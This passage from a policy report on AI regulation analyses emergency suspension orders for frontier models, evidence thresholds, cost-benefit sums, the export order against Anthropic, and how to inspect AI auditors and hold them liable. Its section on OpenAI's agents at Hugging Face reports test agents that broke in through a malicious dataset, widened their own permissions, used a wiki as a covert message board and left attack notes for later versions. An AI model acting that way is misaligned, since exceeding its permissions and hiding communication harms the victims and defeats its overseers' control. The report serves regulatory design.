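4. The authority informs the European Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the measure stands. If somebody does, the Commission has six months to decide whether it was justified.

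An authority that spent 20 working days on the evaluation and gave the company the full 15 to correct the problem would reach the third step after seven weeks. Authorities can move faster in an emergency, and they can also act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. These rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but some of the duties an authority would check, such as those on certain high-risk systems, start later.

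The AI Office, part of the Commission, instead oversees general-purpose models like Alder's. The Office can evaluate a model itself, including after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can impose the fines described earlier if the developer refuses. It has had these powers only since 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

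The Commission does not have to show that harm is imminent, so it could deal with model C's weakness before anyone exploited it. But the Act has no counterpart to the provisional order, which has fixed dates for a hearing and for expiry, so in a crisis the Commission and the developer would have to improvise the timetable.

### What "imminent" requires

The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now even if the harm could be years away. A model with a 2% chance of contributing to a pandemic in the next three years might qualify. A court could instead decide that "imminent" means a catastrophe is about to happen, in which case the Secretary could rarely act in time.

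American workplace safety law defines imminent danger more usefully, as a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious harm immediately, or before officials could remove it through ordinary enforcement. In the earlier example, Alder ordinarily had 28 days to report its response to a new weakness, so the Secretary would ask whether the harm could reasonably occur within that time. It could if the trick for getting virus instructions is already circulating online. A danger that depends on abilities only Alder's next model might have would not meet this test, and the Secretary should use a slower remedy.

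#### How much evidence

The Secretary will often have only one worrying test result. Suppose 2% of new frontier models are dangerous in a particular way, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones but also 5% of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, it would correctly flag 18 of the 20 dangerous models and wrongly flag 49 of the 980 safe ones. So a flagged model would have only a 27% chance of being dangerous (18 out of 67).

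If a second test of the same accuracy also flagged the model, the chance that it is dangerous would rise to about 87%. That figure holds only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. A second laboratory that reused the first one's questions would mostly repeat its errors. The 2% share of dangerous models is a guess, and if the share were only 0.2%, one flag would mean a chance of about 3%.

The Secretary should therefore need less evidence for a short order than for a long one. One credible test that identifies a specific route to harm could justify a provisional order, and officials could use the 45 days to arrange a second test by different people. A final order should require the result of that second test, unless the developer refused to allow it. A renewal should require evidence that the developer's repair failed or that the developer never made one.

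The bill partly follows this pattern by requiring a full finding only for final orders. It does not define the "adequate evidence" the Secretary needs at the hearing. In federal contracting, the same phrase means enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. That standard is acceptable for an order lasting a few weeks but too low for one the Secretary can keep renewing.

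#### The cost of waiting: the Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Faulty sensor data had activated software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. On 7 November, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered airlines to add pilot instructions to the flight manual and let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

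The FAA estimated in December that without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Because those crashes would be spread over several decades, the risk might have looked tolerable for the few months a repair would take. On 10 March 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day. On 12 March the FAA said its review gave "no basis" for a grounding, but it ordered one on 13 March after new evidence linked the two flights.

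The grounding came 135 days after the first crash. By coincidence, a provisional order and one final order under the FRONTIER Act could together last 135 days. Temporary orders starting in November 2018 could have kept the aircraft grounded while Boeing worked, and each stage would have required a new decision.

The FAA responded to the danger with a partial measure. It gave pilots new instructions that relied on them recognising the failure and reacting within seconds. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by accepting a new filter or a warning to users without testing whether it works.

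The case does not prove that regulators should always act on the first alarm. The second crash is well known, while groundings that would have prevented nothing are hard to count. The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing and airlines billions of dollars. An AI regulator would usually have less evidence than the FAA, which had wreckage, flight recorders and decades of accident statistics. It would therefore be more likely both to suspend a safe system and to leave a dangerous one running.

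### Does a suspension pay?

At $5 million a day, a 45-day suspension would cost Alder $225 million. Let *C* be that cost, *H* the harm the model could cause, *p* the probability of the harm without a suspension, and *r* the share of the harm that the suspension would avert. The suspension is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *H* > *C*.

If the harm is $1 billion and the suspension would avert all of it, *p* must be above 22.5%. The 27% from a single positive test would be just enough. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

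| Assumption changed | Probability above which suspension pays |
|---|---|
| None | 22.5% |
| Half of attackers would switch to another model | 45% |
| The harm also includes 50 deaths, at $10 million each | 15% |
| Customers lose another $10 million a day | 67.5% |
| The harm is a pandemic that kills 10 million people | About 1 in 444,000 |

A regulator who followed the method in the last row would suspend nearly every capable model, based on probabilities too small to measure. A suspension order should therefore depend on evidence of a specific route to harm, not only on a very large *H*.

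The customers in the fourth row may lose more than money. If a hospital uses model C to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, a sudden shutdown could injure patients. Security teams may lose the tool they use to find weaknesses while attackers keep using a competing model. The order must include a timeline for compliance, so the Secretary could give hospitals 72 hours to switch to an older model while cutting off the general public immediately. Large customers should test a substitute in advance, as hospitals do with backup generators.

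The table does not account for misuse of the power. A Secretary who could cost a developer $225 million without going to court might win an unrelated concession, such as a favourable contract or the developer's silence about a government policy, just by mentioning a possible suspension. Nobody would publish or review such a threat. This risk is a reason to require early court review and published reasons, but any law that let officials act quickly would carry some of it.

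### Restricting part of a system

The sum so far compares a full suspension with doing nothing, but the Secretary would have other options. The bill allows an order to cover particular users, purposes or means of access, or to apply only while specified safeguards are missing. For model C, the Secretary could order Alder to block detailed answers on virology for everyone except vetted laboratories. Suppose this would cost $1 million a day and avert 80% of the harm. If there is a 10% chance of a $1 billion harm, the options compare as follows:

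| | Cost over 45 days | Expected harm averted | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No order | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Block virology answers | $45 million | $80 million | $35 million |
| Suspend the model | $225 million | $100 million | −$125 million |

The partial order is clearly best here. Full suspension would be better only if the chance of the harm were above 90%. If the possible harm were $100 billion, the 20% of the risk that remains under the partial order would matter far more, and full suspension would be best even at a 10% chance.

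The 80% estimate depends on whether Alder can enforce the restriction. If the same trick defeated the new block, the partial order would avert almost nothing. Plover should test the block before the Secretary relies on it, and the order should provide for a full suspension if the block fails.

#### Models inside the company

A developer can take a model off the market and keep using it internally. That may be acceptable if the danger is misuse by outsiders. But a model that could escape its developer's control may be most dangerous on the company's own computers, because staff there often remove filters and give it more tools. The bill therefore covers development and internal use as well as deployment.

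Officials would find it much harder to check such an order. Anyone can see whether a public chatbot has been shut down, but checking whether Alder's staff are still running model C requires access to its computing records. The Secretary could have Plover compare those records with the order every few days. The order should also let a small team keep running the model offline, because Alder may need it to find the cause of the problem and test a repair.

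#### Modified and derived models

If a suspension order covered only the original model, Alder could fine-tune model C for a day, call the result model C2 and sell it. The bill prevents this by applying the order to any modified version of the model. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers any model that someone later trains "in substantial part" on the suspended model's outputs, weights or internal workings.

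"Substantial part" needs a number. Developers often train new models on text from older ones. Without a number, if 30% of the training data for Alder's next model came from model C, Alder would not know whether it could release the new model. That model might be safe, or it might have inherited the dangerous ability. The Secretary could apply the order to any model with more than 5% of its training data from model C until it passed the test that model C failed.

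The rule on derived models would rarely bind a competitor, because an order applies only to the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A rival that had copied model C's abilities by training on its answers could continue unless the Secretary issued a separate order. The automatic rule also would not cover a model trained before the order, unless the Secretary named it.

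#### Published weights

An order works on model C because Alder controls the computers that run it. If Alder had published the model's weights and 20,000 people had downloaded them, deleting its own copy would change almost nothing. Those people would probably not be acting "in concert" with Alder, so the order would not bind them. Many would live outside the United States, and none would need Alder's permission to remove the filters.

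An order could still slow the spread by making Alder take down the files and stop releasing updates. But *r*, the share of the harm that suspension averts, might be only 5% for a model with published weights, and an order would then almost never be justified under the formula. Intervention is therefore more useful before publication. Under the bill, releasing weights can trigger a new risk assessment, but the developer faces no waiting period. Congress could require developers to give 30 days' notice before publishing a frontier model's weights, so that an IVO or a government institute could test a version without filters while the Secretary could still stop the release.

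### The export order against Anthropic

The government has already restricted frontier models without a law designed for the purpose. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required a licence before any foreign person could access them, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It came ten days after the executive order on voluntary testing described in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*.

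An official told Axios that the administration acted because another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, meaning get around its safeguards, and because the administration had failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within a few weeks.

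The order applied only to foreign users, but Anthropic took both models offline for everyone to comply, Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reported. It probably did so because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. Officials later authorized release to certain trusted partners. The department ended the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models*. Anthropic then restored Fable 5 with extra cybersecurity safeguards, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

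The outcome resembles what a good emergency order should achieve: a short interruption, a repair and a return to service. The procedure was poor.

- The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.
- An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog found that the department had cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but had restricted all foreign nationals. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.
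- The department did not consult other agencies. An official told Congress that it did not have to, S&P Global (2026) reported.
- The use of export law was unprecedented and worried developers and their customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic would have received written reasons and a chance to fix the weakness. If it had asked for a hearing, it could also have seen the evidence. The Secretary would have had to decide whether one company's claim showed an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That claim might have been enough for a provisional order.

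But the Act would have given Anthropic less protection than it appears to offer. If the company had applied for a hearing on day 1, the Secretary could have waited until day 31 to decide, almost two weeks after the restriction ended. During that time, a court could have reviewed the order only on constitutional claims. The Act requires the Secretary to consult only the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary appoints, so one department could still have acted alone.

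The Act might not have stopped the department from using export law. Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action taken for that reason would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. A future Secretary could avoid this rule by describing the concern as foreign espionage. A court would then have to decide whether catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real reason, and statements like the one to Axios would be important evidence. Congress should apply the same deadlines and rights of review to any order that takes a frontier model offline for security reasons, whatever law officials cite.

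### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-hosting company. They got in through a malicious dataset, gave themselves wider permissions and moved through the company's internal network, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI said the agents ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one.

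In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials, a database and some source code. Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in the software it shipped.

An emergency order could not have stopped this breach, because nobody who could ask for one knew about it. OpenAI learned what had happened only when Hugging Face published a blog post, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, which cites Reuters. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the incident, starting only when it had grounds to believe that one had occurred. Hugging Face could have reported first, since the bill lets members of the public submit incidents. But the Under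 Secretary must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. Reports from victims should get the same priority as reports from developers.

The models had behaved oddly earlier, during testing, and one agent had reportedly left notes about its attack for later versions to use. An IVO that monitored the test logs might have noticed these signs and referred the matter if it considered the risk catastrophic and imminent.

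That condition is the main difficulty, because a lawyer could argue either way about whether the incident met it. The known damage was far below $1 billion, and nobody died. The agents seem to have been looking for material related to a benchmark test, not trying to cause mass destruction. However, a model had evaded its developer's control and carried out a cyberattack, and both are among the routes to catastrophe that the bill lists. The bill requires a foreseeable risk of great harm, so the Secretary would not have to wait for the harm to occur.

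*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers would have to report a loss of control even if it caused no harm, but the government could act only on the risk of a very large event. A near miss would therefore lead to a report and perhaps an extra assessment, while the model kept running with the same internet connection.

LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* reports that OpenAI later admitted its agents had also used a German wiki as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broken into a nonpublic Australian government health portal. A regulator that had waited for proof of catastrophic risk after the first breach would have had no power to make OpenAI check its other tests.

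Suspending GPT-5.6 Sol for all its users would have been excessive, because the breach came from an internal test. Congress could let the Secretary issue a narrower containment order after any confirmed loss of control, without a finding of catastrophic risk. For 14 days, the developer could run the models involved only on computers with no route to the internet, and would have to search its logs for similar incidents. The order would lapse sooner if an outside tester tried to get out of the test environment and failed. If the order had cost OpenAI $1 million a day, the $14 million total would have been about 6% of the cost of the 45-day suspension in Alder's case.

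## Inspecting the auditors and holding them liable

A regulator cannot tell from an audit report whether the auditor did the work. Heron might write that it examined 150 of Alder's release decisions when it opened only 40 and copied the rest from Alder's own spreadsheet. To find out, someone has to read Heron's files, repeat some of its checks or hear from a person who was there.

### How the United States inspects company auditors

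Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to oversee the firms that audit public companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and smaller firms every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Inspectors review some of each firm's audits, mostly risky ones. The board must publish a report on each inspection.

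The most widely used measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. An AI regulator should measure the same thing, because an auditor who did not check the logs did a bad audit even if the developer had kept every promise.

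Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Audits inspected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| **Big Four together** | 26% | 20% | 8% | 256 |
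| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |

Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. These figures do not show what share of all audits is deficient, because inspectors favour risky audits.

#### Better auditors or a weaker inspector?

The fall in the Big Four's rate from 20% to 8% in one year is hard to interpret. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that the regulator may have become more lenient. It estimates that a fall this large had a 1 in 14,000 probability of happening by chance, and that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%.

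The PCAOB has lost power. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees it, has replaced all but one of its board members and cut its budget and staff. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a larger bill with a clause abolishing it, but the Senate removed the clause. The board brought 37 disciplinary actions that year, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). One law firm told auditors in July 2026 that there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

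None of this proves that the board softened its reports, and the post's claim is openly speculative. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that inspectors still found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025. The Big Four's rate had also been low in 2020, at 12%. But outsiders cannot settle the question, because the law keeps draft reports and firms' challenges to them secret.

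An AI regulator could prevent this doubt by publishing how many findings it dropped or changed after an auditor objected, and why. It should also report results separately for audits it picked at random, since those rates can be compared from year to year.

One PCAOB practice is worth copying. The board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problems by then. The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix problems quickly, without a court case. The board published such criticisms of one firm in March 2026 (PCAOB, 2026).

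#### Who could inspect an AI auditor's files

The FRONTIER Act's top tier would cover roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, so a regulator could inspect every IVO's files each year instead of sampling them. The July text from the U.S. House would require IVOs to keep each unredacted report and its supporting material for at least five years and show them to officials on request, but it would not require routine inspections.

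Compliance auditors would get even less scrutiny. The bill would require the developer to keep the audit report, but would not require the auditor to keep its working papers. California's AB 1405 is better on this point because it requires auditors to keep the evidence for their results for at least 10 years. However, the text on CalMatters only says that the state agency may investigate after someone reports a violation. The agency should try to establish routine inspections by regulation. If the agency cannot, the legislature should expressly authorize them.

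### The PIP breast implants

A regulator that only reads an auditor's files can miss a fraud, because the files may accurately record what a dishonest company chose to show. The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women worldwide received PIP implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system.

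TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, and PIP's staff hid the evidence of the fraud before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine the purchase records, which would have shown that PIP was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. The French health regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures.

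Alder could deceive Heron in the same way by running its weapons test on a safer version of a model and presenting the logs from that test. An inspector who read Heron's file would find the logs in good order. Comparing the fingerprints of the tested and released versions would reveal the deception, as comparing gel purchases with implant sales would have at PIP.

#### What the courts held

PIP was bankrupt, so women who had received the implants sued TÜV Rheinland. TÜV Rheinland replied, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too.

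In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But once it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to do its job. The court left the conditions for liability to national law.

National courts then reached different results. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected one woman's claim in 2017. In 2020, in a health insurer's case, it accepted that a notified body could be liable to patients and sent the case back to a lower court. The Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

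The EU has since required notified bodies to make an unannounced visit to each medical device manufacturer at least once every five years and to test samples of certain products. An AI law should likewise list the checks an auditor must always make. Otherwise, a court may decide years later that the auditor never had to make them.

### Back-checks, tips and incidents

A back-check tests both the auditor and the company. An AI regulator could check release decisions with the method used in Gujarat. If Heron had passed 10 bad decisions among the 150 it sampled, a second auditor who rechecked 30 of the 150 at random would have about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the 10. If Heron had passed only one, the chance would be 20%. Heron must not know in advance which 30 the second auditor will choose.

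The Under Secretary's power to order extra assessments would allow such checks on IVOs. Congress should extend that power to compliance audits, whose results are easier to repeat.

Complaints cost less, but the company that hired the auditor is unlikely to complain because it benefits from a lenient audit. The auditor's junior staff are a better source because they know which checks they skipped, and so is the next auditor, who sees the same records a year later. Under AB 1405, auditors may not stop their employees from reporting violations to the agency, the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or retaliate against those who do. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection for an IVO's employees. A law should also require a new auditor to report serious errors in its predecessor's work, which it may otherwise keep quiet about to avoid a dispute.

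A regulator can also compare past audit opinions with later incidents. After each incident, it should review the last audit report and check whether the weakness existed at the time of the audit, whether it was within the audit's scope, and whether a competent auditor would have found it. If the weakness arose after the audit, the incident is not evidence against the auditor. Incidents are also too rare to identify bad auditors reliably, and an auditor who approves a dangerous model may go years before an incident exposes the mistake.

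### Suspending and removing auditors

California's two laws and the federal bill set different grounds for removing an auditor. The SB 813 entries, taken from the text on GovBuddy, are matters the agency's procedures must take into account.

| | SB 813 (law; procedures due by 2028) | AB 1405 (law; registration from 2029) | FRONTIER Act, IVOs (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishonesty | Material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports or disclosures | Any violation of the Act, such as a false signed statement that the audit followed its rules | A materially misleading plan; a knowing misrepresentation in a report |
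| Lost independence | Conflicts of interest that impair independence | Interests or relationships likely to impair independence | A material change that compromises independence from the AI industry |
| Poor work | Failure to follow standards, keep adequate documentation or show competence | Failure to follow recognized standards or assign competent staff | Serious departures from the plan; obsolete methods; assessed models that prove unsafe |
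| Poor cybersecurity | Yes | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Result | Possible suspension or termination | Possible removal and referral to the Attorney General | Mandatory loss of licence |

AB 1405 requires the agency to give an auditor notice and a reasonable opportunity to "cure or contest" its removal before removing it. That is fair for a minor lapse, such as forgetting to update an address. But if Heron could cure a false report by issuing a correct one, it would risk very little by lying. The agency should specify that an auditor can contest a finding of deliberate falsehood but cannot cure it.

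The federal bill has the opposite problem. An IVO that fails to comply with its obligations must lose its licence, and the bill sets no lesser penalty. Read literally, the bill would take away an IVO's licence for sending one report a day late. Officials would probably ignore small breaches, and might ignore large ones too if there were only three IVOs. In 2005 US prosecutors agreed not to pursue KPMG over fraudulent tax shelters if it paid $456 million and met other conditions. Arthur Andersen's collapse had left only four large accounting firms, and a conviction might have destroyed another. An AI regulator needs fines, limits on new clients and temporary suspensions, so that it can punish an auditor that the audit regime still needs.

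#### When an assessed model proves unsafe

Under the bill's most unusual ground for removal, an IVO must lose its licence if a model it verified fails to achieve acceptable risk mitigation. This does not apply if the IVO identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer did not make.

This rule would remove careful IVOs as well as careless ones. Suppose Plover is careful and misses only one serious weakness in ten. Over five years, the models it assesses have 10 serious weaknesses in total. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A careless IVO that misses four in ten would almost certainly miss at least one. If every miss were discovered, the rule would remove nearly all careless IVOs and about two-thirds of careful ones.

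An IVO could protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of, with a correction for each. If Plover sent Alder 200 recommendations, the three urgent ones would be hard to find, and Plover could say after any accident that it had warned Alder.

The rule is also hard to apply. A model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster might pass the bill's cost-benefit test and then cause one, so a disaster does not prove that the IVO was wrong. The Under Secretary would have to repeat the whole assessment to decide whether it was.

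Connecticut has a better rule for its pilot program, which will let the state approve up to five IVOs. Governor Ned Lamont has signed the law, SB 5, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, but the pilot does not start until July 2027. In an April analysis of the bill, the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) explained that the state may withdraw approval if a verified model causes a harm the program was meant to prevent and the harm "reflects a material deficiency" in the IVO's methods. This protects a careful IVO that was unlucky, but the state cannot withdraw approval on this ground until the harm has happened.

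Congress could combine the two approaches. An unsafe model would trigger an inspection of the IVO's files, whether or not anyone had been hurt. The IVO would lose its licence only if a competent assessor following the approved plan would have found the weakness.

### How often inspectors must succeed

In the earlier example, Heron would profit from a false report if its chance of being caught was below 10%. The same threshold applies to an auditor that would gain $2 million from a false report and lose $20 million in business if caught, so inspectors must catch more than one false report in ten.

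Catching a dishonest auditor is hard because several steps must all succeed. Suppose inspectors open one file in three, recognise 60% of the false reports they read, and remove the auditor in half of those cases. The chance of being caught and removed is then ⅓ × 0.6 × 0.5, or 10%. Even with a third of files inspected, the auditor would lose nothing on average by lying.

The required chance also depends heavily on the penalty and on how much the client is worth.

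| Situation | Gain from lying | Loss if caught | Chance of being caught must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | $2 million | $20 million | 10% |
| Removal and a $10 million fine | $2 million | $30 million | 7% |
| Removal, but a more valuable client | $6 million | $20 million | 30% |
| One-year suspension | $2 million | $5 million | 40% |
| The auditor only has to correct the report | $2 million | $1 million | No chance is high enough |

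The same calculation applies to careless auditing, but the penalty is usually smaller. The PCAOB's fines in 2025 averaged less than $500,000 per disciplinary action. If an auditor saved $300,000 by skipping work and risked a $500,000 fine, the chance of being caught would have to exceed 60% for the expected fine to exceed the savings.

These calculations treat the audit firm as one person, but the partner who wants to keep Alder as a client may have moved to another firm by the time anyone notices a false report. The PCAOB can bar individuals from auditing public companies, but the FRONTIER Act would license only organisations. The Under Secretary should keep a list of individuals barred from signing audit reports.

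The bill also prohibits IVOs from knowingly making material misrepresentations, but its fines apply only to developers. An IVO that lied to the government could still face prosecution under the general federal law on false statements.

### Whether victims should be able to sue

Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that led to death or serious physical injury. In those cases, the injured people, or representatives of the injured or dead, could sue. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a law that protects makers of vaccines and treatments during health emergencies. Under that definition, the IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious and very great risk.

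An assessor who lied to keep a client might meet that definition, but one who signed a report without reading the logs probably would not. Victims would need "clear and convincing" evidence and could not demand the IVO's documents until the court had resolved any motion to dismiss. A company that lost $3 billion in a cyberattack with no injuries could not sue the IVO at all. Rep. Trahan's office left this immunity out of its summary of the bill.

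The immunity has two odd limits. It covers only accidents above the bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. If Plover's carelessness contributed to an accident that killed 20 people, their families could probably sue it for negligence, but they could not if the accident killed 60. The immunity also covers only IVOs, so Heron could still face a negligence suit as a compliance auditor.

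#### Attracting auditors

Without some protection from liability, few organisations might apply for licences. Kestrel, the nonprofit with $9 million in yearly income, could not pay for a $1 billion accident. Even if the chance of a court finding it liable for one were only 1 in 1,000 each year, the fair price of full insurance would be $1 million a year, or 11% of its income. A real insurer would charge more or refuse to cover it. Large accounting firms could bear the risk more easily, so full liability might leave auditing to them.

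Full liability would also do little to prevent the worst disasters. Suppose that skipping a $300,000 retest would raise the chance of a $10 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. The expected harm is $1 million, so Plover should do the retest. But if Plover has only $20 million in assets, a court cannot take more than that, and Plover's expected loss from skipping the retest is $2,000. An inspection with a 5% chance of costing Plover $20 million in future business would be a much stronger deterrent, with an expected loss of $1 million.

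#### What immunity gives up

Lawsuits have uses besides deterrence. They compensate victims. The bill would still let victims sue the developer, but the developer might be bankrupt, as PIP was. The health-emergency law has a compensation fund for people who cannot sue, but the bill borrows that law's definition without creating a fund. Victims' lawyers can also force companies to hand over documents that a regulator never asked for. These lawyers do not answer to the government, which matters if political leaders can weaken an audit regulator as quickly as they have weakened the PCAOB.

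The bill would therefore remove most lawsuits without replacing them with routine inspections or fines. Congress could instead make IVOs liable for negligence up to a fixed amount, such as $20 million per assessment, and require them to carry insurance for that amount. Liability for lies and reckless work would have no cap. Germany similarly limits what auditors of listed companies owe the company for ordinary negligence to €16 million per audit. Small IVOs could probably buy that much insurance, and insurers would have a reason to check the IVOs' work.

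The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for requiring developers to carry liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged the risk would lose its own money, while an IVO would lose only its reputation and perhaps its licence. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and a policy capped at $1 billion would give them little reason to worry about a pandemic that cost $100 trillion. Insurance seems better suited to covering common, smaller harms than to replacing inspected auditors.

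### What a passed audit is worth in court

Legislators can also use liability to encourage developers to get audited. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a "carrot" of immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits, alongside the "stick" of ordinary lawsuits and a "net" of no-fault compensation. SB 813 originally offered immunity, but the final law only makes an audit relevant evidence.

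That clause is neutral because it refers to whether an audit "has been performed" and does not require a good result. If a victim sued Alder over harm from model C, Alder could present the audit as evidence of care, and the victim could cite its finding about the late weapons test. An audit of weapons tests would not help Alder much if the harm came from an agent that deleted a hospital's records.

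Treating an audit as evidence rather than as grounds for immunity also affects which audits developers buy. Suppose Alder faces a $50 million lawsuit and has a 40% chance of losing without an audit, so its expected loss is $20 million. A thorough audit costs $2 million and a superficial one $300,000. If the court can judge the audits' quality, the thorough one might reduce Alder's chance of losing to 30% and the superficial one to 39%.

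| | Thorough audit | Superficial audit |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $2 million | $300,000 |
| Net benefit if the audit is evidence | $3 million | $200,000 |
| Net benefit if the audit brings immunity | $18 million | $19.7 million |

If an audit gave Alder immunity, Alder would choose the superficial one. When the audit is only evidence, the thorough one is worth far more, provided that judges and juries can tell the two apart. Alder's lawyers would call either one "independent". A report that states the audit's scope, limits and number of checks would make it harder to pass off a superficial audit as a thorough one, as would a public record of the regulator's inspections of the auditor.

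Under Connecticut's rules, as its General Assembly described them in April, a developer can use its verification as evidence only when a private party sues for personal injury or property damage, and only for a risk that the state approved the IVO to verify. The developer loses that benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. The verification is not admissible when the state brings a case.

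The condition about corrections is especially useful. The FRONTIER Act has no penalty for refusing an IVO's recommendations, but a developer in Connecticut that refuses a required correction loses its evidence when someone sues. California's law lacks this condition, though a victim's lawyer could still tell the jury that the developer ignored its own auditor.

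## Staffing and paying for the regime

Audits, inspections and back-checks need people who understand frontier models, and developers are trying to hire the same people. In December 2026, developers covered by the Illinois law had about 13 months left to find their first auditors.

### Who could do the work

Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Illinois law describes "a profession that does not exist". They run AIQA Global, a company that sells AI assurance, so they would gain if the profession developed. But they are right that no existing type of organisation has everything an auditor needs.

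| Type | Examples | What they can already do | What they lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting and certification firms | The Big Four, Schellman | Check records against written controls and sign an opinion | Methods for auditing frontier models |
| Evaluation laboratories | METR, Apollo Research | Test models and question a developer's reasoning about risk | Experience of formal compliance audits |
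| Government institutes | The UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart | Run tests that need secret information | Power to demand access |

SB 315 bans only financial interests, and an unpaid research agreement may not count as one. Malackowski and Malackowski therefore go too far in suggesting that research relationships with developers disqualify many of the laboratories.

Few people have both the technical and the governance skills that audits require, and those who do often get lucrative offers from the companies they would audit, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026). Miles Brundage, whose proposal for assurance levels appeared in January, suggests "dream teams" that combine people from audit firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities. His nonprofit, AVERI, works on standards and does not plan to conduct audits.

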